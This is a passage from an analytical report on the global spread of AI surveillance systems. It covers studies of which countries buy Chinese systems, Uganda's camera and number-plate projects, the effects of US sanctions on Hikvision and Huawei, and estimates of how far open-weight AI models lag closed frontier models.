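Neither 71% figure means much unless we know how common middle-income and less-than-free countries are overall. In the dataset that Beraja and colleagues use, 63% of countries are autocracies or weak democracies. Although their definition is different, this suggests that Huawei's customers may be only a little less free than the world as a whole. The two groups also overlap heavily. Their shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of the agreements must be in countries that are both middle-income and less than free. The profile therefore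 can't show whether income or politics matters more.

Beraja and colleagues offer a more systematic comparison. They replaced regime type in their equation with 167 other characteristics, one at a time, each time comparing countries above the median with those below it. Several did about as well as regime type's 22 points:

| Countries above the median in | China's tilt towards them (percentage points) |
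|---|---|
| Energy production | 29 |
| Size of labour force | 24 |
| Population | 22 |
| Riots | 21 |
| Anti-government demonstrations | 3 |
| Military spending | 10 |
| GDP per head | −19 |
| National income per head | −24 |

Some associations in a list this long will be accidental. The largest figure, −36 points, is for the number of book titles published per head, which more likely reflects a country's wealth than any effect of publishing on whether it buys Chinese cameras. The findings on population and income per head also partly overlap, because if two countries have equal GDP, the one with more people has a lower income per head.

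This exposes a weakness in the headline result. The equation controls for a country's total GDP but not for its income per head, and mature democracies tend to be richer. Some of the 22 points that Beraja and colleagues attribute to politics could therefore reflect income. An equation that included both regime type and income per head could separate the two effects, which testing the characteristics one at a time can't do.

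Income probably affects purchases differently in the poorest and richest countries. Feldstein found AI surveillance in fewer than a quarter of sub-Saharan African countries in 2019 and thought technological underdevelopment was the likely reason. The richest countries can buy from anyone, and some have their own suppliers. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that invest less in AI at home are more likely to import it from China. China's best customers should therefore be middle-income countries with enough money to buy a system but no domestic supplier, which matches the CSIS profile.

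### Face recognition deals and Huawei projects

Carter and Carter linked Huawei's transfers to large populations, low incomes and Chinese aid. Autocracies received more in a simple comparison, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the other characteristics, including income per head. Neither natural resources nor a coup attempt in the previous year made a difference.

Carter and Carter point out that face recognition deals follow a different pattern from Huawei's transfers as a whole, so this finding need not contradict Beraja and colleagues. The patterns differ mainly because most of the money in Carter and Carter's data went on communications, and democracies have as much use for mobile networks as autocracies do. Costa Rica, one of Latin America's most vibrant democracies, is the fourth-largest recipient. The share of its people using the internet rose from 36.5% in 2010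 to 82.7% in 2021, which Carter and Carter attribute partly to Huawei's equipment.

Such data could hide a strong political pattern in surveillance purchases. Suppose democracies and autocracies each receive $90 million of ordinary telephone equipment, while democracies receive $7 million of surveillance equipment and autocracies $14 million. Autocracies are buying twice as much surveillance equipment, but their total is only 7% higher. With 153 projects of very different sizes, nobody could detect a 7% difference.

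A single large customer can also change the result. Democracies received 55% of Huawei's $1.6 billion in transfers, but Indonesia alone received $391 million. Carter and Carter say that autocracies received nearly 70% of the rest, though their rounded totals imply about 60%. Beraja and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only whether a sale took place, so Indonesia counts no more than Malawi.

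The most likely explanations for the disagreement are the difference in products and the missing control for income. The choice of benchmark does not explain it. China sells other frontier technologies to both groups of countries almost equally, so its tilt in surveillance AI would be about 22 points with or without subtracting the benchmark. The face recognition deals are the better evidence for predicting who buys surveillance because they cover the right product. But Carter and Carter's result is a good reason to treat 22 points as closer to a maximum than a central estimate.

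### Purchases after unrest

The evidence on unrest avoids the problem of income because it compares each country with itself over time. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide. They tested whether an autocracy or weak democracy was more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in its more turbulent years, after accounting for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

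A rise in unrest of one standard deviation goes with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal in the same year, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 15 points in the simplest version and from just above 0 to 19 in the version with the most controls, so the effect is on the edge of what the data can detect. It is smaller for smart city deals alone, at 4 to 6 points.

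The timing makes the link between unrest and purchases more believable. Purchases were not unusually high two years before the unrest, which makes a general build-up of policing a less likely explanation. They were not higher in the two years after it either. Mature democracies showed no such increase, and their estimates are slightly negative. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, which suggests that some governments were strengthening their security forces in several ways at once.

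It is less clear whether the response is specific to China. Beraja and colleagues report no such effect for American surveillance AI, but the American estimates are larger than the Chinese ones, at between 11 and 24 points. Their standard errors are around 14 points, so the data can't show whether frightened governments turn to China in particular or to any available supplier.

There are two other reasons for caution. GDELT's measure of unrest includes investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. A same-year response is also surprisingly fast for a large public contract. The Philippines took two years to go from a financing memorandum to a signed agreement. Unrest may mostly speed up deals already under discussion, or prompt a government to expand a system it already has.

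Coups seem to matter less than protests, since Carter and Carter found no increase in Huawei transfers after coup attempts. This makes sense if governments want the technology to watch crowds, because street cameras offer little protection against a country's own generals. The finding could also reflect the large amount of telephone equipment in their data.

### Using this in a forecast

Forecasts of which countries will buy should start with the problems a government faces and whether it can pay to address them. Crime, city populations and income are reasonable predictors, though nobody has published an estimate that separates their effects. Regime type should change the forecast of whom a government buys from more than whether it buys. An autocracy with close ties to Beijing is a likely customer for Huawei, while a rich democracy is at least as likely to buy surveillance AI but will probably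 get it from another supplier.

Timing is harder to predict, because demand can jump after a shock. The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 Chinese deals in fourteen years, so it had at most a 16% chance of making one in a typical year. A large rise in unrest would raise that chance to roughly 23 to 26%. If a jump in food prices caused unrest on that scale in twenty such countries in the same year, a forecaster should expect about five of them to sign Chinese deals instead of three.

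A smooth logistic curve cannot represent such clusters, so its yearly predictions should have wider margins than its long-run total. Not every extra deal would add an adopter, because some of the twenty governments would already have a system. Others might only be buying sooner than planned. In the simplest version of the unrest estimates, purchases fall by about 2 points in the following year. That dip could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if unrest brought some purchases forward without creating new ones.

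## Do the systems work once bought?

A government that buys a surveillance system during a year of protests may not get it working until long after the protests end. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed a theory of "adoption capacity" to explain which armed forces can make use of a new way of fighting. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can adapt its recruiting, training and operations to it.

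A state that can't afford an innovation may find a substitute, such as an ally that already has it. A rich state may still fail to adopt one if it would have to reorganise its forces. Police surveillance needs an organisation that includes technicians who repair cameras, operators who watch the screens, detectives who follow up the footage and prosecutors who take cases to court.

Organisational capacity is harder to measure than money. Horowitz measured terrorist groups' flexibility by their age, and critics argued that size would be a better measure. For a police force, useful measures include the number of technicians and the share of cameras that work. Uganda is a good case because its parliament and press have made many such figures public.

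### From a pilot to a national system in Uganda

In July 2014 Huawei gave Kampala's city authority a tracking system worth $750,000, according to New Vision's *KCCA receives multi-media tracking system* (2014). President Yoweri Museveni had watched a video demonstration and was impressed. Carter and Carter describe a system of 20 cameras at 10 points in the city, which seems to be the same one.

Human Rights Watch's *Uganda Rights Concerns Over License Plate Tracking* (2023) describes how Museveni responded with a nine-point security plan in 2018 after motorcyclists murdered several prominent Ugandans. In 2019 the government bought $126 million of camera technology from Huawei for the national system, 168 times the value of the pilot. It financed most of this with a commercial loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank.

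Uganda's police cameras were installed quickly. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* says installation began in July 2019 and the first phase was complete by the end of the year. It probably began earlier, because BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019) reported in mid-August that about 2,500 of the 3,200 cameras planned for greater Kampala were already up. The police staffed 83 monitoring centres with 522 operators. If the operators work in three equal shifts, each one on duty has about 19 cameras to watch.

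Keeping the cameras running proved harder. A second phase added 2,446 cameras in other towns and on highways, for a total of about 5,700. Matooke Republic's *Police explain why 450 CCTV cameras are non-functional* (2022) reports that in March 2022 the police denied that the system was failing on a large scale but said that road and building works had affected 450 cameras. Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question* reports that a parliamentary committee later put the cost of fixing the first two phases at 187 billion shillings (about $50 million), or 40% of the original price.

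An unnamed source told the *Daily Monitor* that one police region had a single network technician for more than 600 km of optical fibre. The source also said that cameras in Kampala lacked the memory cards the design called for, so they could lose footage during power cuts. Officers with technical training reportedly hid their qualifications to avoid a posting to the camera department, where a graduate constable earned no more than a colleague who had left school after four years of secondary education. These details come from only one person, but they are the kind of failure Horowitz's theory would predict.

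The government disputes this. A minister told parliament that the cameras were performing at an average rate of 85% to 95%, according to UG Bulletin. Even at that rate, about 280 to 850 cameras would be out of service at any time. The minister and the source could both be right, because a camera can be switched on and still fail to deliver footage when a detective needs it.

The anecdotal evidence is also mixed. *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* (Kimathi, 2026) reports that camera footage helped identify the gunmen who tried to kill the minister Katumba Wamala in 2021. But the chair of parliament's defence committee has complained that when a police officer was murdered near a camera, the police could produce no pictures of the killers.

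### Delays between contract and operation

A second Ugandan project cost twice as much as the Huawei cameras and has worked far less well. In July 2021 the government announced an agreement with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, for number plates that police could track electronically. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 a parliamentary inquiry had heard that the cost had risen from $123 million to $257 million. The inquiry had also heard that the company had installed none of the 350 cameras it promised and was relying on existing police cameras. Of 5,110 plates made for government vehicles, 1,499 (29%) had reportedly stopped working, and police could reportedly trace a stolen vehicle only within four days of the theft report.

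Kahinda Otafiire, who was internal affairs minister during part of the project, called the system "useless". He also told MPs that the police had no part in procuring it, according to the Parliament of Uganda. If so, the police had little say in the design of a system they would depend on. The project's defenders ask for more time. The Independent Uganda's *Russian firm says it can install 1,500 digital plates daily* (2026) reports that the company has the staff and equipment to speed up, and its headline attributes supply delays to disruptions in global shipping. In The Independent Uganda's *Digital Number Plates* (2026), Museveni warns MPs not to draw conclusions before hearing from all the technical teams.

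Long delays have also affected projects in other countries:

| System | Agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's police network | August 2010 | Completed, then idle for many years |
| Kampala pilot | 2014 | Still unfinished in September 2016 |
| Safe Philippines | November 2018 | Abandoned by May 2022, never built |
| Kampala, first phase | 2019 or earlier | Complete in late 2019 |
| Uganda's number plates | July 2021 | None of the 350 cameras installed by October 2026 |

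These cases are not a representative sample, since reporters pay more attention to failures. But they do show that a forecaster who estimates the usual delay from finished projects alone will underestimate it, because the slowest projects are still unfinished.

When adoption is growing fast, even a moderate delay between agreement and operation greatly reduces the number of countries with a working platform. On the logistic curve with a ceiling of 150 countries, the total passes 51 in 2017 and reaches 80 in 2019. If Greitens's dates mark agreements and every platform took two years to start working, about 51 of the 80 countries had a working platform in 2019. Cancelled projects would lower the number further.

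### Evidence on crime

Huawei claims that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its safe city systems cover. CSIS compared this claim with figures from Kenya's National Police Service for Nairobi and Mombasa, where Huawei had installed its equipment the year before. The police recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. Jili (2022) notes in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* that it rose in 2018 as well.

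The police figures don't prove that the cameras failed, because they cover whole cities, while Huawei's claim may cover only the districts with cameras. Reported crime can also rise because a new command centre makes crime easier to report. But Huawei has published no data that would let anyone check the 46% figure, and its other claims invite doubt. In one presentation, Huawei credits its system with raising "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2% to 98.3% in a city it calls only "XX".

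According to Inter Press Service, the Institute of Development Studies' 2026 survey of 11 African countries, including Kenya and Uganda, found "no compelling evidence" that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Wairagala Wakabi, the survey's co-editor, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments Are Using “smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that this holds for every country studied. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), by the law firm CMS, adds that court records show few prosecutions.

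The survey's researchers belong to a digital rights network that opposes mass surveillance, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that the systems have no effect. Uganda's two phases would allow a fairer test, because researchers could compare the change in crime in Kampala after the first cameras arrived with the change in towns that didn't have them yet, although the pandemic in 2020 would complicate the comparison.

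Cameras are likely to have a small effect where the courts are weak, because a camera helps convict a robber only if several other things also go right. Suppose cameras cover the scenes of half of all robberies, 90% of them are working, police can identify the robber from 30% of the recordings, and prosecutors bring 20% of those cases to trial. The cameras then lead to 27 trials for every 1,000 robberies (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.027). Repairing every broken camera would raise this to 30, while doubling the share of cases that reach trial would raise it to 54.

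Uganda's courts were severely backlogged when the cameras arrived. In 2019 the country had about 400 prosecutors for 42 million people, and the average wait for a hearing was four years. BusinessLIVE reports that an advocacy group's own camera filmed a 2016 robbery in which a guard was killed. The group gave the video to the police, who said months later that they had lost the file.

### Effects on repression

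A government that wants to watch a known opponent can skip most of these steps, because it already knows whom to look for and may not need a conviction. Carter and Carter's study is the best evidence on whether technology transfers help governments do this, though it covers internet control rather than street cameras.

The difficulty is to know how repressive a country would have become without Huawei's equipment. Carter and Carter use a "generalized synthetic control" method, which builds an artificial comparison for each recipient. In simplified form, the model is:

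repression = effect of Huawei transfer + controls + λᵢ·fₜ + error

Here fₜ stands for trends that affect many countries in year t, such as the general spread of censorship, and λᵢ is how strongly country i follows them. The controls include income, protests, coups and elections. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the common trends using only countries that have not received a transfer.
2. Use at least five years of each recipient's history before its first transfer to estimate how strongly it follows those trends.
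3. Project the recipient's later path without the transfer, and subtract this from what happened.

For example, a country's score might have moved half as much as the common trend before its transfer. If the trend later rises by 0.6 points, the method projects a rise of 0.3. If the score actually rises by 0.7, the estimated effect is 0.4.

The scores come from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. For transfers of at least $1 million, Carter and Carter estimate these effects, with standard errors in brackets:

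| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.40 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.05) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.14) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.20 (0.14) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.21 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.18) |

On V-Dem's filtering scale, the average autocracy scores 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22 points, so an effect of 0.40 is 18% of the gap. In their summary, Carter and Carter put the effects in autocracies at 20% to 25% of the gap for filtering, shutdowns and monitoring, and about 10% for arrests.

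The effects take one to two years to build up, then hold steady or rise slowly. Ten years after the transfer, they amount to about 35% of the gap for shutdowns, nearly 25% for filtering, nearly 20% for monitoring and 11% for arrests. Shutdowns may show the largest effect because they need the least skill. An official can order one without analysing anything, while an arrest for a post requires finding the post and its author.

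Carter and Carter conclude that transfers have no clear effect in democracies, and attribute this to courts, a free press and active civil societies. The evidence that democracies differ from autocracies is convincing for filtering and shutdowns, where the gap is about three standard errors. It is much weaker for social media monitoring, where the estimate for democracies is half the one for autocracies. That difference of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.21 if the two estimates are independent. Huawei's equipment may therefore have increased monitoring in democracies too.

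The experts may simply assume that a country with many Chinese projects has become more repressive. Carter and Carter tested this by looking at Chinese aid and weapons, and neither had a similar effect on the scores. Nor did general growth in internet and telephone access. It is harder to rule out that some governments had already decided on a crackdown and bought the equipment as part of it. In that case the transfer may have helped the crackdown, but the study's estimate of its effect would include some repression that would have happened anyway.

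Many governments also have tools of control that nobody has seen them use. Researchers have found Huawei devices that can inspect and block internet traffic in 72 countries, but have documented their use for censorship in only 18. The number of countries using them for censorship is probably higher, because governments seldom announce it.

### Help from the vendor's engineers

A buyer that lacks skilled staff can rely on the seller's. According to the 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Ugandan police had put spyware on the phone of the musician and opposition leader Bobi Wine but needed help to use it. Carter and Carter describe how the police turned to Huawei engineers who shared their office. The engineers helped officials intercept Wine's encrypted messages and track his location. Police then raided a concert where opposition politicians planned to speak, and arrested Wine and dozens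 of supporters.

Huawei called the allegations unfounded, and SecurityWeek reports that Uganda and Zambia also denied them. Zambia's denial is hard to accept because its ruling party had announced on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked and arrested four bloggers, according to The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019). The investigation found no evidence of spying on Beijing's behalf.

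The police began tracking Wine in 2018, before most of Kampala's cameras were up and years before anyone could show that the cameras made the streets safer. Uganda could therefore watch an important opponent before it had a national camera system. Carter and Carter suggest that Huawei may offer this kind of help because some governments have bought surveillance tools and then struggled to use them.

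Outside expertise is less dependable when a system needs constant upkeep. In Kenya, Jili reports, Huawei and the telephone company Safaricom operate and maintain the police system. Uganda had to change its arrangements after the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei in 2019, and the interior ministry gave the maintenance work to a private Ugandan firm. Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* describes a letter of May 2026 in which Museveni accused officials of holding up a payment of 31 billion shillings (about $8 million) to the firm to extract kickbacks. A few visiting engineers may be enough to follow a handful of opponents, but 5,700 outdoor cameras need regular maintenance, and the firm that does it has to be paid.

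## Did sanctions and sales bans slow the spread?

The American sanctions that disrupted the upkeep of Uganda's cameras were one of several attempts since 2018 to restrict the surveillance trade. These restrictions shut Chinese companies out of some markets, mostly in rich countries, but there is little sign that they kept the technology from other buyers, and most were not meant to. Only the US Entity List could have reduced supply worldwide, and only indirectly, by making parts harder to get.

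### What each restriction forbids

The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive American goods, software or technology without a licence from the US Commerce Department. The department added Huawei in May 2019. That October it added Hikvision, Dahua and several AI companies, including the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, over the repression of Uyghurs in China's Xinjiang region. A listed company can still sell to anyone, so Kenya's police and American shops could go on buying Hikvision cameras. The listing restricts the parts that go into the cameras, such as processors and hard drives, but goods made outside the United States are generally exempt if controlled American content makes up no more than a quarter of their value.

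The US purchasing ban applies to buyers instead. A 2018 defence law barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision, Dahua and Huawei video equipment starting in August 2019, and from hiring contractors that use such equipment starting a year later. The contractor rule has a slight effect outside the United States, because an American contractor may have to replace the cameras in its Nairobi office, but it doesn't limit what the Kenyan government buys.

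Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission before they can be sold in the United States. In November 2022 the commission stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua models until the companies could show that the equipment would not be sold for public safety or other security uses. This closed part of the U.S. market, but earlier approvals stayed in force.

Other governments mostly limited their restrictions to their own buildings. Britain told its departments in November 2022 to stop installing cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law at sensitive sites. Australia said in February 2023 that it would remove such cameras, after an audit found more than 900 devices. Canada went further in June 2025 and ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business. None of these measures affected sales in other countries, and Hikvision remained in Britain.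 Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still lists a factory there.

Brookings describes two further American measures. Bans issued in June and December 2021 bar Americans from investing in certain surveillance companies, though in SenseTime's case the list named a subsidiary rather than the parent. In 2020, the State Department published nonbinding guidance on how American companies should vet foreign buyers of surveillance products.

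### Hikvision and Dahua after the listing

Hikvision's foreign sales more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, which suggests that the Entity List did not badly damage its ability to supply other countries. The table compares 2019, which was mostly over when Hikvision was listed, with 2025. The figures come from Hikvision's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) and the 2025 report.

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
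| Overseas revenue (billion yuan) | 16.2 | 34.3 |
| Domestic revenue (billion yuan) | 41.4 | 58.2 |
| Overseas share of revenue | 28% | 37% |
| Gross margin on overseas sales | 45.9% | 46.5% |
| Units sold, home and abroad (millions) | 142 | 267 |
| Research spending as a share of revenue | 9.5% | 12.7% |

Some of the rise comes from inflation, a slightly weaker yuan, and newer products such as robots and smart-home devices. Without those products, Hikvision's overseas revenue in 2025 was 27.2 billion yuan, the $3.8 billion given earlier. Even if Hikvision had sold none of these products abroad in 2019, its main overseas business would have grown by 68% in six years.

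It is harder to estimate how much Hikvision would have sold without the restrictions. Its overseas revenue grew by 14.4% in 2019 and by an average of 13.3% a year over the next six years. At the 2019 rate, it would have reached 36.5 billion yuan in 2025, and actual revenue was only 6% below that. But one year is a weak guide to the trend, and if revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a year, the shortfall was 29%. The accounts therefore rule out a collapse in overseas sales but not a moderate loss.

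Growth slowed much more in China, from 16.2% in 2019 to an average of 5.8% a year. A shortage of parts should have hurt sales both in China and abroad, so weak Chinese demand is a better explanation. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) cites adjustments in government spending and property investment at home. Hikvision also complains of "standing, severe repression in some foreign countries" but promises to raise the overseas share of its revenue.

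Much of the expansion was in places that had imposed no ban. In 2019 alone, Hikvision set up companies in places including Indonesia, Thailand, Egypt, West Africa, Central America and Azerbaijan to expand its foreign sales channels. Hikvision reports that its sales in developing countries are still growing rapidly, and that more than 30% of its international revenue now comes from outside its distributor network. Losing a rich market may even have led the company to try harder in poorer ones, although it was already expanding there.

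Growth in Hikvision's main overseas business fell from 8.4% in 2024 to 4.7% in 2025. This may be because governments are removing its equipment and private buyers are reluctant to buy it, but growth would probably have slowed anyway, since the company already sells almost everywhere.

Dahua's revenue has grown more slowly than Hikvision's. Dahua reported growth of 10.5% for 2019 (Dahua Technology, 2020) and 1.2% for 2020, its first full year on the list (Dahua Technology, 2021). That was also the first year of the pandemic, which held back Hikvision too. Hikvision's overseas sales grew by 8.6% in the first half of 2020, while its domestic sales shrank by 1.5% (Platonov, 2020, *China's Surveillance Giant Hikvision's Shares Up 11% Thus Far in 2020*). By 2025 Dahua's revenue had reached 32.7 billion yuan (Quartr, *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings summary*), 25% more than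 in 2019. Hikvision's revenue rose by 60% over the same period.

The two companies face similar restrictions, so something else must explain much of the difference between them. Dahua also kept selling abroad, where it earned just over half its revenue in the first six months of 2025, according to Dahua Technology's *2025 Semi-Annual Report* (2025). Its gross margin was 48% abroad and 36% in China, which gives it a strong reason to keep exporting.

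### Refusals to sell

Beraja and colleagues found 23 American companies in their trade data, three of which had announced bans on some of their own sales. IBM's ban depended on the buyer's political system, Microsoft's covered police departments, and Google's covered all governments. Microsoft's best-known pledge, made in June 2020, applied only to police in the United States, so it did not restrict sales to foreign ministries.

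Beraja and colleagues found that China's sales already leaned towards autocracies before 2018, the year they date the first ban. This suggests that American withdrawal, which could have sent governments refused by IBM to Huawei, did not cause the tilt. The estimate for those years is less certain because it leaves out more than half the deals.

After 2017, American sales shifted away from mature democracies and toward autocracies and weak democracies. Averages in the trade data imply that this second group made about 40 deals with American sellers between 2008 and 2021. Beraja and colleagues found that countries in the group that bought more American surveillance AI during unrest tended to have declining election quality afterward. The pattern is noisier than the one for Chinese imports, and neither shows that the technology caused the decline. It does suggest that political scruples did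 not stop such sales.

This evidence covers who bought from whom. It doesn't measure how many purchases the refusals prevented, but that number is probably small because most of the governments concerned could buy from other sellers.

### Why one seller's ban does little

Suppose four companies sell face recognition systems, and each independently has a 60% chance of offering one that a particular government can afford and use. The chance that none of them does is 2.6% (0.4⁴). If one company refuses to sell, that chance rises to 6.4% (0.4³), so the refusal stops about four governments in a hundred. If that company were the only seller, its refusal would stop 60 in a hundred.

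The actual market looks more like the first case. Brookings names producers in at least seven countries besides China, including Axis in Sweden, Bosch in Germany, Hanwha in South Korea, NEC in Japan and NtechLab in Russia. Their products differ, and a police force that wants a complete platform on credit has fewer options than one that wants only cameras. Stopping Chinese exports could still have had a large effect in countries that relied mainly on Chinese suppliers, but no American measure stopped those exports.

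Buyers can also switch between Chinese companies. Uniview, a smaller camera maker, had fitted more than 4,000 cameras to an Indonesian bank's cash machines and equipped nearly 100 electricity substations in Jakarta. The United States did not add Uniview to the Entity List until December 2024, more than five years after Hikvision. Brookings pointed out in 2022 that thousands of Chinese surveillance companies were not on the list and could still buy American technology.

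IBM seems to have recognised the limits of acting alone. In 2020 it called for government controls on exports of face recognition, which would also have bound its American competitors. Sellers in other countries could still have taken the business.

### The case that restrictions worked

If the restrictions slowed the spread, they most plausibly did so by limiting access to chips. According to Brookings, Chinese surveillance companies relied heavily on American chips and storage. Platonov notes that Hikvision also had close ties to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company. In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories that use American equipment from making chips for Huawei, so Hikvision stood to lose a Chinese supplier as well as American ones.

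Hikvision appears to have prepared for supply disruptions. Its inventory almost doubled in 2019, from 5.7 to 11.3 billion yuan, while revenue rose by only 16%. Hikvision attributes the larger inventory to growing sales and production, but it was listed less than three months before the end of the year, and some of the extra stock was probably a reserve of parts. Dahua said it had taken "various measures" in response to its own listing, and its *2020 Annual Report* (2021) describes backup designs and a wider range of suppliers.

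These precautions seem to have worked. Hikvision made 148 million units in 2019 and 277 million in 2025, and its overseas margin did not fall, so replacement parts cannot have been much more expensive relative to its prices. But unit counts are a poor measure of quality. A company short of advanced chips could still make plenty of ordinary cameras but fewer of the powerful servers that search footage from a whole city. Hikvision's accounts don't separate these products well enough to show whether this happened. SenseTime was less exposed because it mainly sells its own software, although it still needs chips to train and run it.

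The restrictions may have raised less visible costs, such as research spending. Hikvision would have spent about 3 billion yuan (roughly $400 million) less on research in 2025 if it had spent the same share of revenue as in 2019. But that share had already risen from 7.6% in 2017 to 9.5% in 2019, and much of the later spending went on AI models, so sanctions can explain only part of the increase.

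Huawei matters more than Hikvision for the number of countries with police platforms, and the timing in its case seems more consistent with sanctions having had an effect. The United States listed Huawei in 2019, and adoption in Africa slowed after that year. Uganda's change of maintenance firm shows that sanctions could disrupt a system already in use. However, Guinea chose Huawei for its new system, and cuts in Chinese lending and waning African interest would probably have slowed adoption anyway. Sanctions may have contributed to the slowdown, but there is no good evidence that they were the main cause.

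Reputation could have had an effect even where the law did not apply. American officials argued that US investment gave Chinese surveillance companies prestige, and Brookings judged in 2022 that public exposure was making it harder for companies to claim ignorance of their part in China's surveillance. Hikvision and Dahua probably did lose customers this way in countries where voters and journalists objected. But a British town council could avoid the controversy by buying from Axis or Bosch instead, which would leave the number of cameras much the same. Governments that wanted the systems for policing dissent had less reason to care about a supplier's reputation.

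A tougher measure might have done more. In 2022 the United States was considering sanctions on Hikvision under the Global Magnitsky Act, a human rights law that allows the government to freeze a company's assets and bar Americans from doing business with it. Banks in other countries often avoid anyone under such sanctions for fear of losing access to the dollar. Unlike the Entity List, the sanctions would therefore have made it harder for Hikvision to get paid in Jakarta or Nairobi. Brookings reported that they were expected to seriously threaten the company's ability to operate around the world.

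## How fast do frontier AI capabilities spread now?

AI capabilities spread much faster than police platforms, which a government may wait years to receive after ordering. In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly as capable as the best closed models of three to eight months earlier, depending on who tested them. This delay is called the capability lag, and it is the best available measure of how soon outsiders can possess a frontier capability. Outsiders can often use the capability sooner through a paid service, but very few can produce it.

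### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same tests, and subtract the release dates:

capability lag = release date of open-weight model − release date of earliest closed model with an equal or higher score

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which reached several of the same scores.

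After an open-weight model is released, the lag grows by a day every day until a better one appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had reached 93 days. Estimates made on release day are therefore lower than averages over time.

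All these figures measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, but a forecaster wants to know when open-weight models will match today's closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, points out that only the first can be measured yet. If closed developers have just made an advance that is unusually hard to copy, the measured lag won't reflect it until somebody copies it.

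### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model available lagged behind closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average lag was four months, but Epoch used a lenient rule for catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

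The gap in scores supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can break into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

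AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. An attack on one network, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

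In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's hacking index in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this lag as counted back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so about two months of the lag may have built up after the announcement. The reported figure therefore does not necessarily mean that the lag had grown since AISI's tests.

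The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and maths. To combine them, it borrowed a method from exam marking that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

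Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

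CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates a shorter lag for that model, about six months overall and four on hacking, which agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and gives the longest estimate, eight to ten months where the questions are private, compared with four to six where they are public.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
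|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, general index | 6 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day, general index | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |
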